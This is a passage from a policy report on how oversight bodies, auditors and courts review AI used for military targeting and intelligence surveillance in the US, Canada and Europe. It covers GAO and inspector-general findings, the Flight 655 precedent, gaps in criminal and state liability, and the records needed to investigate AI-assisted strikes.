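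Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) can examine any federal department's national security work and see everything except Cabinet confidences. On 27 October 2025 it notified ministers of a review of AI in this work. The notification, *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025), covers how departments define, use and govern AI, and allows for independent inspections of some technical systems. NSIRA wants the review to provide a baseline for later ones. It listed the review as in progress in December 2025, and no report appears to be public. The Canadian Security Intelligence Service planned to pilot AI for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026).

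NSIRA's technical reviews may prove more useful for assessing individual models. *Technical Assurance Review (TAR) of a Specific CSE Activity* (2026) explains that NSIRA made these short reviews, which rely on independent technical analysis, a permanent programme in February 2026. NSIRA also found that the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic spy agency, broke a law against directing its activities at Canadians when it analysed information from an electronic device, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Cyberspy agency breached law by directing actions at Canadian* (2026). The finding did not depend on the use of AI, but it shows that Canadian limits can apply to analysis as well as collection.

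In 2016, Canadian Federal Court judge Simon Noël ruled that the country's intelligence service had illegally kept data about people who posed no threat. The service's data analysis centre had used the data for years. Noël is now the Intelligence Commissioner, and ministers need his approval before certain surveillance and dataset authorisations take effect.

### When the output comes from a foreign partner

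Suppose an American agency sends the Dutch AIVD the names of ten people in Rotterdam whom a model has linked to an armed group from intercepted messages. American overseers can examine the model, but their strictest rules protect US persons. The CTIVD, which oversees the AIVD, can see the list and check how the AIVD used it, but has no right to inspect the American model or its data. Neither country's overseers can review the whole process from the intercepted messages to a decision in Rotterdam.

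The 2021 judgments address part of this problem. A state may not ask a partner for intercepted material to get round its own legal limits. Because agencies often cannot tell how a partner obtained its information, the receiving state must apply the same safeguards to anything that could come from interception, which would include the ten names. States that send material must also ensure that the recipient has safeguards against abuse. Sweden lost its case partly because its law did not require officials to consider individuals' privacy before sharing. These rules govern how agencies obtain, protect and pass on information, but they set no accuracy standard for a partner's model.

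National mandates leave further gaps. Foreign partners sometimes send GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, reports that contain confidential or legally privileged material. IPCO says the Commissioner's remit does not include overseeing the receipt of such material. GCHQ voluntarily refers it to a Judicial Commissioner, and IPCO has asked the government to make these referrals a legal requirement. The CTIVD's 2026 investigation did not cover sharing with foreign services, although the committee supervises some transfers separately.

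Secrecy agreements can make oversight harder. Under the "third party rule", an agency may not pass on a partner's information without the partner's consent, and agencies have sometimes cited the rule to withhold information from their own overseers. Germany's Constitutional Court held in 2020 that the rule must not obstruct independent oversight of the foreign intelligence service. The ruling gives German overseers access to what their agency received, but not to the partner's files.

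Oversight bodies in different countries can each investigate their own side of the same intelligence exchange. The bodies in Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland did something similar before 2018, when each examined how its own country's services shared data on foreign fighters. They compared methods, but secrecy laws prevented them from sharing classified findings. A joint review of a shared AI model would face the same barrier unless governments changed those laws.

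As the receiving agency, the AIVD could act sooner by requiring partners to mark names that a model produced, state the model's known error rates and describe the kinds of data behind each result. If a partner refused, the AIVD could treat the names as unverified leads and look for evidence from another source before starting surveillance or passing them to a military headquarters. The CTIVD would not need to see the American model to check whether the AIVD had done so.

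## Inspectors general and government auditors

American auditors, like most inspectors in Britain, the Netherlands and Canada, usually review a system after it has entered service and can only recommend changes. But auditors can ask for the records of a whole programme, whereas a legal adviser sees one target file at a time. They have so far used this access mainly to examine how the Pentagon manages AI, and much less to find out whether its models lead people to break the law.

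### What an inspector general can demand

The Pentagon, the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, each have an inspector general. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives them access to the staff and records they consider necessary. The Pentagon's office of inspector general (DoD OIG or, more recently, DoW OIG) relied on this right in June 2026 when it announced a check on unfinished recommendations on AI. The notice, *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (DoW OIG, 2026), gave four offices five days to name contacts, including a general or senior executive.

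Inspectors general can also subpoena documents from companies, which is especially useful for AI because the supplier often holds the training records and test results. The Pentagon's inspector general can subpoena testimony as well from people outside the federal government, such as a supplier's engineers.

Many inquiries begin with a complaint. NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) records 4,089 contacts in the six months to March 2026, of which 143 became actionable complaints or referrals. Intelligence staff with classified concerns have a separate channel under a 1998 law. If a complaint alleges a serious abuse or a breach of law in an intelligence activity, the inspector general has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the department then has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. An analyst could probably use this channel to report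 that officers had approved a model's nominations without reading them, against orders, but could not use it to object that the model was a bad idea, because the law excludes differences of opinion about policy.

Inspectors general can investigate complaints about the quality of intelligence. In 2015 an analyst at Central Command complained that senior officials were distorting assessments of the war against Islamic State. The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2017 that the evidence did not support the most serious accusation, but that the command had managed its analysts badly. A complaint that a command hid a model's errors could lead to a similar inquiry.

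Inspectors general report to Congress twice a year. Their reports, such as NGA OIG's autumn edition, have headings for attempts to interfere with the inspector general's independence and for information that officials refused to provide.

### Where the powers stop

An inspector general cannot order anyone to adopt a recommendation or shut down a program. According to DoW OIG's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2026), the office calls a recommendation "resolved" once managers agree to it or propose a suitable remedy, even if nothing has changed yet, and "closed" only after checking that they have acted.

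The Inspector General Act also lets the Defense Secretary forbid an audit or subpoena that requires access to sensitive operational plans or intelligence, if this is necessary to protect national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days, and the Secretary must give reasons. Target files consist largely of operational plans and intelligence, so a close audit of AI-assisted targeting would almost certainly fall within this power.

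Officials can obstruct an inquiry without forbidding it. When the inspector general examined Hegseth's use of the messaging app Signal to discuss strikes in Yemen, Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. DoD OIG (2025) concluded that sending such information over Signal could have harmed personnel and missions. An inspector general can establish what a Secretary did but has no power to discipline one, and the report's only recommendation was that a Central Command security office review its procedures for marking classified information.

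Secrecy limits what the public can learn even from a completed inquiry. DoD OIG (2026) lists the report on the 2026 evaluation of Maven as classified, with no redacted version.

### The Government Accountability Office

GAO works for Congress, so it sits outside the departments it audits. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves a single 15-year term and is removable only by Congress, through impeachment or a joint resolution. GAO can compare several departments, whereas an inspector general normally examines one. GAO has a legal right to see the departments' records, although intelligence agencies have long resisted its audits.

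Most GAO audits start with a law or a request from Congress, while inspectors general often choose their own subjects. The Pentagon inspector general's office told DefenseScoop that it started the Maven evaluation on its own initiative after assessing operations and risks across the department.

GAO's recommendations are not binding either, and the Pentagon's record on those about AI is mixed. The department met an earlier recommendation on AI strategy by setting up an annual review of whether the strategy needed updating. It only partly agreed with another recommendation, to set a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce. By September 2025, it had given GAO no update on that recommendation beyond a plan from the previous year.

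### What inspectors general have found on AI

In 2021 the inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NSA announced a joint evaluation of how the NSA was integrating AI into its interception work, and planned to compare its practice with defence and intelligence guidance on AI. In August 2023 the Pentagon's office completed a classified evaluation of how the defence intelligence agencies use human language technology, which includes software that transcribes and translates speech. Both subjects could be relevant to how a model selects or summarises intercepts.

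The office's next evaluation of AI covered the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The inspectors first planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI products and how it wrote strategy and policy. They narrowed the work to strategy and policy after finding basic documents missing, and said they would consider evaluating the products later.

DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that a directive defining the office's role, due in June 2022, was still a draft in June 2024. An accompanying instruction and a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy were also still drafts. Officials blamed the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff. The delays left other parts of the department unsure what the office was responsible for.

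The inspectors recommended completing all three documents. The office neither agreed nor disagreed, but it supplied the finished plan, and the inspectors closed the recommendation about it. GAO now cites a directive that sets out the office's role. But the June 2026 notice still lists the evaluation, published more than 18 months earlier, among those with open recommendations.

Missing paperwork affects who can stop a faulty model from being used to support strikes. If nobody knows which office sets AI policy, a commander who discovers a high error rate may not know whom to tell, and there may be no one with the authority to make other commands stop using the model.

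### The Maven evaluation

The Pentagon and NGA inspectors general opened a joint evaluation of Maven in September 2024 and finished it in February 2026. The objective, according to DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* (2024), was to assess how effectively NGA had integrated Maven into its imagery work and supplied it to the rest of the department.

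The DoW OIG lists a single recommendation and classifies its text, but NGA's inspector general published an unclassified summary. The inspectors found that NGA had made "significant progress" and was following department policies in supplying the technology, but had no formal process for prioritising, standardising or maintaining Maven's AI capabilities. They recommended a written process, with milestones and a way for users to submit requests.

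This result provides little evidence about targeting. The evaluation's published objective concerned integration, and the summary gives no figures for missed objects or false detections. The evaluation also covered only part of Maven. NGA took over the image-analysis services in December 2022, while the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office took over the rest. By autumn 2026, a body called the Super Intelligence Office was supporting the Maven Smart System, according to an official release in Soldier Systems (2026). The evaluation therefore covered the models that mark objects in images, but apparently not the platform officers use to choose a target and match it with an aircraft.

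The lack of a formal process could still matter to a lawyer. If nobody standardises the models, two commands may run versions with different error rates, and a legal review of one would not cover the other.

No public audit of the Maven Smart System itself, or of AI-assisted targeting generally, appears to exist. According to Defense One, the platform has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data, so one audit of it could now cover work that would once have required several. Three inquiries under way in 2026 could touch on the subject:

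- NGA's inspector general began a "management alert" in March on the agency's support for targeting. Its objective is classified.
- The Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation in May of the targeting cycle at Southern Command, the headquarters for Latin America, as DoW OIG (2026) lists.
- Also in May, Platte Moring, the Pentagon's inspector general, became lead inspector general for the Iran war. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon inspector general leading comprehensive government-wide oversight of Iran war* (2026) reports that Moring was preparing a joint oversight plan with the State Department's acting inspector general.

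The Southern Command evaluation could come closest to examining legality, because the targeting cycle includes the check on whether an attack would be lawful, but its title does not mention AI. The Iran inquiry has a better opportunity to examine AI, since Maven's largest known use in combat was in that war. However, it also covers the rest of the war, the State Department and foreign aid, so it may give targeting software little space.

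### GAO's survey of ten AI uses

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 gives the broadest public picture of how the Pentagon oversees its AI. The Senate committee that drafts the defence bill had asked for the review. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI uses as of February 2026, but that the true total was probably higher.

Between June and August 2025, GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components about one AI use each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The uses included software that automatically recognises targets, processes surveillance data or supports tactical decisions. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarises the main answers.

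| Question about the chosen use | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the component taken any step on governance? | All ten had |
| Has it set up, or begun to set up, an oversight body? | Nine had |
| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities? | Seven had |
| Do any requirements match the Responsible AI tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the outputs after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
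| Has the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |

GAO's Alissa Czyz told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain some of the gaps. The three "don't know" answers matter most for legal review, because without monitoring nobody will notice that a model needs a new review. The four offices that had found no risks are more worrying than the six that had, because any AI system used in military operations carries some risk, and those four may not have looked for it.

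Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports two written comments about problems that would be serious for targeting software. A Marine Corps respondent said the Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, where most targeting software runs. An Air Force respondent said suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

There are few central staff who could help. A 2023 memorandum authorised ten posts in the Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were occupied in February 2026. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during the office's reorganisation. The council through which components share advice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, which officials blamed on competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four components said they had problems during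 that gap that the council could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 plan remained unfinished.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter with defined responsibilities and a meeting schedule, and that it address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the department had carried out neither by 22 October, and the Pentagon did not answer NPR's question about when it would. GAO cannot make its recommendations legally binding, but Congress can, and GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out its earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and staffing.

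### What ten answers cannot show

The survey can show that a problem exists but not how common it is, because it covered fewer than 3% of the reported uses, one from each component regardless of size. GAO warns that the results do not describe the whole department. Even if GAO had drawn ten uses at random, a result of four out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

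Officials also described their own projects. An official who says that a system will be continuously monitored may be describing the plan accurately, but a busy headquarters may not follow it. A monitored system can also make many mistakes, so readers cannot judge from the answers how accurate any of the ten systems was.

GAO's survey leaves out the uses most relevant to this report. Respondents answered before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy and the Iran campaign, although GAO updated its case summaries until March. The ten components surveyed did not include Central Command, which ran that campaign.

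### Buying AI without collecting the lessons

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 purchases by four departments and agencies, including four by the Pentagon. GAO chose those four from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities because the Pentagon, unlike most of the executive branch, does not have to maintain and publish an inventory of its AI uses. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a particular targeting model is on any list that auditors see.

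None of the four bodies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. GAO named contract terms on data rights and testing as examples of what they could share. These terms largely determine what a legal reviewer can examine later. If one command learns that its contract gave it no right to see a model's test results, other commands should hear about it before they sign similar contracts. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to change its policy.

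GAO also found that companies sometimes offer AI to agencies that have not set specific requirements for it. This may bring in useful tools quickly, but it leaves testers and auditors without an agreed standard for judging them.

### Why auditors examine management

An audit compares what an organisation does with a standard, such as a law, a rule or a contract. The department had set a deadline for a directive, so the CDAO evaluation could establish that it was two years late. No comparable American rule sets a maximum error rate for models that nominate targets. The Responsible AI tenets are guidance, so an auditor can report that a project ignored them but will struggle to show that this broke the law.

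Auditors can find legal breaches when Congress has written a specific duty into law. The May 2026 civilian-harm evaluation examined a 2022 plan to prevent and respond to civilian casualties. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the Pentagon had made progress until 2025, then began shutting down parts of the plan, although Hegseth had announced no decision. According to a letter to Hegseth from Crow and Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, the inspector general found that the department no longer had the "personnel and capabilities" to meet its legal duties on civilian harm. ProPublica reports that lawmakers also asked why the department had not cooperated with the inquiry.

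The law on attacks is harder to audit because it depends on what a commander knew and whether the expected harm was excessive. Auditors are not commanders or judges, and many would reasonably hesitate to second-guess a commander's decision. Military investigators do sometimes judge individual strikes. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Air Force's inspector general, a serving general, found mistakes in the strike but no violation of the law of war. But the service inspectors general are part of the chain of command and lack the statutory independence of the Pentagon's inspector general. The Minab inquiry was also a command investigation, and senior officials were still reviewing it in July 2026, according to the Office of Senator Schiff (2026).

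Auditors could avoid most of this difficulty by checking the facts that legality depends on. Without deciding whether a strike was proportionate, they could find out whether staff consulted a second source, how old the newest image was, and whether the file described the building correctly.

A random sample would make such an audit manageable. If auditors checked 300 of the 13,000 targets that the Pentagon says it struck in Iran and found none misidentified, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1%, or 130, were wrong. If they found six misidentified targets, the total would likely be between roughly 100 and 560. Congress would learn far more about targeting from either result than from the existence of an oversight board.

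Auditors could tell a model's errors from an analyst's only if commands labelled model outputs in the target files. The labels would also help legal advisers.

The slow pace of audits is another obstacle. The Maven evaluation took 17 months and the GAO review about two years, while the January strategy sets a goal of fielding new commercial models within 30 days of release. Short, repeated checks of the same measures would suit AI better than a single long report.

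### Dismissals and vacancies

On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. Storch and seven of the others sued. In September 2025 Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but declined to reinstate the plaintiffs, partly because Trump could give the required notice and dismiss them again a month later.

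The notice rule gives Congress time to object but does little to protect the inspector general. Just Security notes that almost a year passed before Storch's replacement took office at the Pentagon. The State Department still had only an acting inspector general in June 2026. Acting officials can run audits, but they have less standing to resist a department head, especially if they hope for the permanent post.

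The Pentagon inspector general's office has not necessarily stopped criticising the department. It published the civilian-harm evaluation under Moring, Storch's successor, but the project number shows that the work began in the 2025 fiscal year, before Moring arrived. An audit of targeting in Iran that Moring planned and published would be better evidence of the office's independence.

Hegseth has also sought to change how complaints work. In a September 2025 speech to senior officers, he said the inspector general process had been "weaponized" and promised "no more anonymous complaints". The Inspector General Act still generally forbids an inspector general from revealing an employee's identity without consent, but the Secretary's speech may deter analysts from reporting a faulty targeting model.

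## Legal responsibility when an AI-assisted decision is wrong

Auditors examine whole programmes, but the relatives of people killed by mistake want to know who is responsible for one strike. Suppose a model nominates a house as a meeting place for an armed group because the phones of four known fighters keep appearing there. An analyst confirms from the location data that the phones are there and accepts the nomination. A commander reads the file, which mentions no civilians, and approves the attack. The fighters had only left their phones at the house for repair, and the bomb kills the repairman, his wife and their three children.

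A prosecutor could consider charging the analyst and the commander for their own acts, or a superior for failing to control them. Another state could claim that the attacking state broke international law, and surviving relatives could sue the company that supplied the model. On these facts, all four cases could fail.

### The analyst and the commander

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians. The accused must normally have acted with intent and knowledge. For a consequence such as a death, this means meaning to cause it or being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The analyst and the commander both thought fighters were using the house, so neither meant to attack civilians. An honest mistake of fact rules out guilt if it means the accused lacked the required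 state of mind. The mistake need not be reasonable, although judges may doubt that a very foolish one was honest.

The outcome depends on what each person knew. If the commander had known that five civilians lived in the house and expected to kill one junior fighter, he or she could be charged with launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. If someone had altered the phone data so that the model would pick the house, that person could be guilty even though the analyst and the commander were not.

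The hardest cases involve recklessness, or knowingly taking a serious risk. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, explains that the required state of mind can range from intent to recklessness, depending on the applicable law. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, but ICC judges have generally read the Rome Statute as excluding it. In one of Coco's scenarios, a general sends an autonomous weapon into a city despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. The general would be much easier to convict under the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard than under the ICC's usual reading.

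A prosecutor might argue that a known error rate shows the commander knew civilians would be killed. If 10% of the names on a long list are wrong, a commander who attacks everyone on it can be practically certain of killing some civilians by mistake. But courts judge each attack separately, and the commander may have good reason to think that any particular target is a fighter. Human analysts also make mistakes at some known rate, so this argument would make most commanders who run an air campaign criminals. The argument becomes stronger as the error rate rises, because a commander who relies on identifications little better than chance is hardly distinguishing between fighters and civilians.

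Automation bias makes a conviction less likely, because an analyst who trusts the software too much still holds an honest belief. In an earlier article, Coco argues that courts must consider this bias when they assess an operator's criminal responsibility. Users of more persuasive software therefore have a better defence, which is an uncomfortable result.

The use of AI does not always make guilt harder to establish. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander whom an experimental audio tool had helped to locate. The strike reportedly killed Biari and more than 125 civilians, and commanders approved it despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings. Scharf and Bazzy use the case to show how AI complicates accountability, but the tool apparently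 led to the right man, so a prosecutor would mainly need to know how many civilian deaths the commanders expected and what military advantage they hoped to gain.

National military law can punish carelessness that is not a war crime. American service members, for example, can face charges for negligent dereliction of duty. After an American gunship destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members but brought no criminal charges. The analyst in the phone case might receive a reprimand for relying on a single kind of data.

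### Command responsibility and "digital subordinates"

Command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, which is easier to prove than intent, and it appears to suit a senior officer who fielded the model without asking how often it was wrong. But that officer is not liable under the doctrine if neither the analyst nor the approving commander committed a crime.

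Scharf and Bazzy propose that courts treat the model as a "digital subordinate". The commander's duty to train soldiers would become a duty to design and test the software properly and correct its errors. The commander would be liable for violations that a responsible superior should have foreseen. They would extend this liability to developers, procurement officers and operators. They also propose a form of accessory liability for people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely.

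The proposal identifies the right failures but fits the existing doctrine poorly. A model, unlike a soldier, has no intent or knowledge, so there is still no underlying crime for the commander to answer for. A procurement officer in the capital also lacks effective control over a field headquarters. International criminal law requires judges to read crimes strictly and forbids extending them by analogy, so judges would have difficulty making this change on their own. Legislators could make it more safely by creating an offence of fielding a targeting system without adequate testing, or keeping it in use after warnings. It would apply to the officer who chose the model, whose decision affected far more targets than the analyst's.

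### What Aegis showed and what the crew believed

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a computerised air-defence system that tracked aircraft by radar and displayed the results to the crew. Aegis did not use modern AI, and the crew had to identify the type of aircraft themselves. The case is still a useful precedent for lethal errors involving decision aids, because several people handled the information and the person who decided to fire never saw all of it.

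The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport the Iranian military also used. The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's accounts.

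| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout the flight | Descending towards the ship |
| Identification signal | A code in a mode that all aircraft can use | A code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside its 20-mile-wide air corridor | Off its route and moving to attack |

The crew first misidentified the aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his equipment, but for almost 90 seconds he left the equipment reading signals from an area near the airport. Investigators thought it had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. He announced an F-14, and the crew entered that label into the system. Another sailor then repeatedly reported that the aircraft was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed these reports on without checking the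 console directly in front of him. The large screens the captain was using could not show altitude in real time.

Navy medical experts suggested that the sailor had unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. So the crew's error was the reverse of automation bias, since they trusted one another over accurate data from Aegis.

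*The Fog of War*, a later account from the Naval History and Heritage Command, gives the computer a larger part in the error. It reports that the captain asked about the aircraft using a track number that the system had since reassigned to an American jet. The answer he got, that the aircraft was descending, was true of the jet. Fogarty's earlier report had found that the kind of track-number mix-up it considered had not occurred.

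Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct and recommended no discipline. His superior, the head of Central Command, still sent the air-defence adviser a non-punitive letter of censure. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended dropping the letter, and the Defense Secretary had it withdrawn. Crowe had at first given the public a false account of the incident. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts his description of an aircraft diving outside its corridor with Fogarty's findings.

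The captain acted on what trusted officers told him, as the commander in the phone case did. If legal guilt depends only on whether each person acted reasonably on what they had heard, a chain of small errors can kill hundreds of people without anyone being guilty.

### The state's responsibility

A state is responsible in international law for what its armed forces do, even when they exceed their orders, and generally even when no one had a guilty mind. The analyst, the commander and the officer who bought the model all act for the state. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* (2022) likewise argues that the state remains responsible for autonomous weapons because a commander authorises their use. The argument is simpler for decision support, since a person also approves each attack.

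The attacking state must still have broken a rule to be responsible. Lawyers disagree about whether an attack on civilians breaches the rule of distinction if the attacker reasonably mistook them for fighters. If it does not, the phone repairer's state would have to rely mainly on the duty to take feasible precautions. It could argue that the attacker should have sought evidence unrelated to phones and measured how often the model wrongly treated a phone's location as its owner's. This claim can combine failures by the supplier's testers, the purchasing office and the headquarters, even if no single person's share would support a criminal charge.

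Some writers would rely less on states of mind. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) suggests that the law is moving towards standards based on effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, partly because AI makes intentions hard to establish. The article discusses cyber operations, so it is weak evidence that states accept such a standard for air strikes.

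Enforcement is the greater weakness. Relatives usually cannot bring an international claim themselves, and the International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction in some form. Iran sued the United States there over Flight 655 in 1989, at first under two aviation treaties. The court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (1996) records that the two governments dropped the case in February 1996 after a full settlement, so the judges never decided whether the United States had broken the law. Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* reported that $61.8 million of the $131.8 million settlement was for the Iranian victims' families. The families had waited more than seven years, and their compensation depended on a deal that also covered other disputes.

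### Why the families lost in American courts

Relatives also sued the United States for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Two of the three judges first rejected the government's argument that courts should not review military decisions. They reasoned that courts had done so in earlier wars and that awarding damages would not interfere with operations.

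The claim against the government failed because a state can be sued in its own courts only with its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims, but excludes those arising from "combatant activities" in "time of war". The court held that "time of war" includes undeclared wars, and read the same exception into the statute on public ships. It reasoned that Congress did not want soldiers to fear lawsuits in battle, and did not want to compensate only a few of a war's many victims. It added that the result would have been the same if the crew had shot down the airliner deliberately.

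The manufacturers had no such immunity, but the court held that federal law blocked the claim against them because neither the government nor its contractors owed a duty of reasonable care to people whom American forces attacked in combat.

The same reasoning would probably protect a supplier of targeting models, because the court treated tracking and identifying the aircraft as part of combat, and a target nomination serves a similar purpose. In *Saleh v. Titan Corporation* (2009), a case about abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, extended the protection to contractors who provide services under military command. This matters for AI companies because their engineers may keep updating a model throughout a war.

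The reasoning in *Koohi* is much more convincing for the captain than for the manufacturer. A captain with a few minutes to save a ship should not have to think about damages, but an engineer has months to test a model, and a lawsuit years later would not slow a strike. The usual objection is that suppliers would pass the cost of liability on to the government through higher prices. Congress could limit that cost by protecting only suppliers that disclosed known faults and met the government's specifications. The Supreme Court set similar conditions for a different contractor defence in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988).

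### The claim that AI creates an accountability gap

The accountability-gap argument is that AI can leave nobody criminally responsible for the unlawful killing of civilians. Criminal law punishes people for what they intended, knew or, in some systems, recklessly risked. An AI-assisted decision involves programmers, buyers, analysts and commanders, and may contain an error that none of them foresaw, while the model itself cannot be tried.

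The premise about criminal law is sound, as the phone case shows. The claim that nobody could have foreseen the error is often wrong for decision support. Testers can measure how often a model fails, even if they cannot predict which house it will get wrong. A ministry that never measured the errors has made a choice, and a government could hold the responsible officials to account for it. The "hard AI crimes" Coco discusses, in which no person's wrongful act explains the harm, should be rare where people choose the system, set its threshold and approve each strike.

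*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who writes about autonomous weapons. Heller argues that a soldier who kills civilians by accident already goes unpunished, and that an accountability gap created by machines matters only if it is larger than the existing one. Flight 655 supports his first point, since 290 people died, no modern AI was involved, and nobody was punished.

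The comparison Heller proposes is reasonable, but error rates alone are not enough to make it. Suppose an army strikes 100 targets chosen by analysts and gets 10 wrong. If software lets it strike 1,000 targets and only 5% are wrong, the error rate halves, but mistaken strikes rise from 10 to 50, with no one to punish for those 50. The comparison is also hard to make because people and software now produce targets together and few armies publish error rates for either.

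Defenders of existing law add that the state is responsible whether or not anyone is guilty. They are right that the conduct counts as the state's, but this does not settle whether a reasonable mistake breaches the law, and it gives the relatives no court where they can bring a claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed a system of "war torts", under which states would compensate civilians for some wartime harm without proof of a crime. That would help the phone repairer's relatives more than a prosecution that would probably fail, but governments have shown little interest in accepting this liability.

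### The records an investigator needs

Fogarty could correct the crew's account only because Aegis had recorded the incident. Officers delivered the data tapes by hand to a Navy laboratory under a documented chain of custody. Analysts used them to reconstruct, second by second, the aircraft's path, the information on each console and every button the operators pressed. Without the tapes, four sailors' belief that the aircraft was descending might have become the official finding. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper from the Naval Postgraduate School, used the investigation's published data to examine the theory of a track-number mix-up.

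An investigator of the strike on the phone repairer's house would need similar records:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether anyone knew of the fault, and which other units used that version |
| Inputs, with sources and dates | Whether the data was old, wrong or altered |
| Output, confidence score and threshold | How strongly the model linked the house to fighters, and who set the standard |
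| Screen as the user saw it | Whether a warning was visible |
| User's actions, with times | Whether the analyst opened the evidence, and for how long |
| Later edits to the target file | When a model's guess became an analyst's assessment |

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so rerunning it cannot replace a stored copy of its original answer. The records should also begin with the first flag. Blanchard and Bruun warn that relying on AI early in the targeting process can make it harder to understand how a decision to use force came about.

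Assaad and Dorsey want states to make auditability a design requirement and to require it at every stage from target development to the assessment after a strike. The Senate committee's draft defence bill includes a similar record-keeping duty, which may not cover decision support. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering each AI system to an identified legal person and checking its authority each time it acts. This would show who was answerable for a system, but it would not have prevented the phone error, because the model was authorised to nominate houses and nominated the wrong one.

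Commanders may object that detailed logs reveal secrets and encourage people to second-guess decisions made under pressure. But armies already protect classified target files, and the logs would also help an officer who had checked carefully prove it. A rule requiring logs also needs a consequence for missing records, or a headquarters could avoid scrutiny by keeping none. One option is to presume, when deciding on compensation, that the missing records would have supported the account of the victims' relatives.

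### Remedies for wrongful surveillance

Mistaken surveillance is harder for its victims to detect than a mistaken strike, because a person whom a model wrongly links to an armed group may never learn that an agency has read their messages. The American government must notify people when it uses surveillance as evidence against them, but even that notice can come late. The defendant in *United States v. Hasbajrami* had already pleaded guilty and begun his sentence when prosecutors told him that some of the evidence came from Section 702 surveillance.

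People who only suspect that they are under surveillance have trouble proving standing, the requirement that a plaintiff show a concrete injury of their own. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups said that their work with foreign contacts made interception of their communications likely. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by five votes to four because their fears rested on a chain of guesses about what the government would do. If an AI model were involved, plaintiffs would also have to show that it had flagged them, which would add another guess to the chain.

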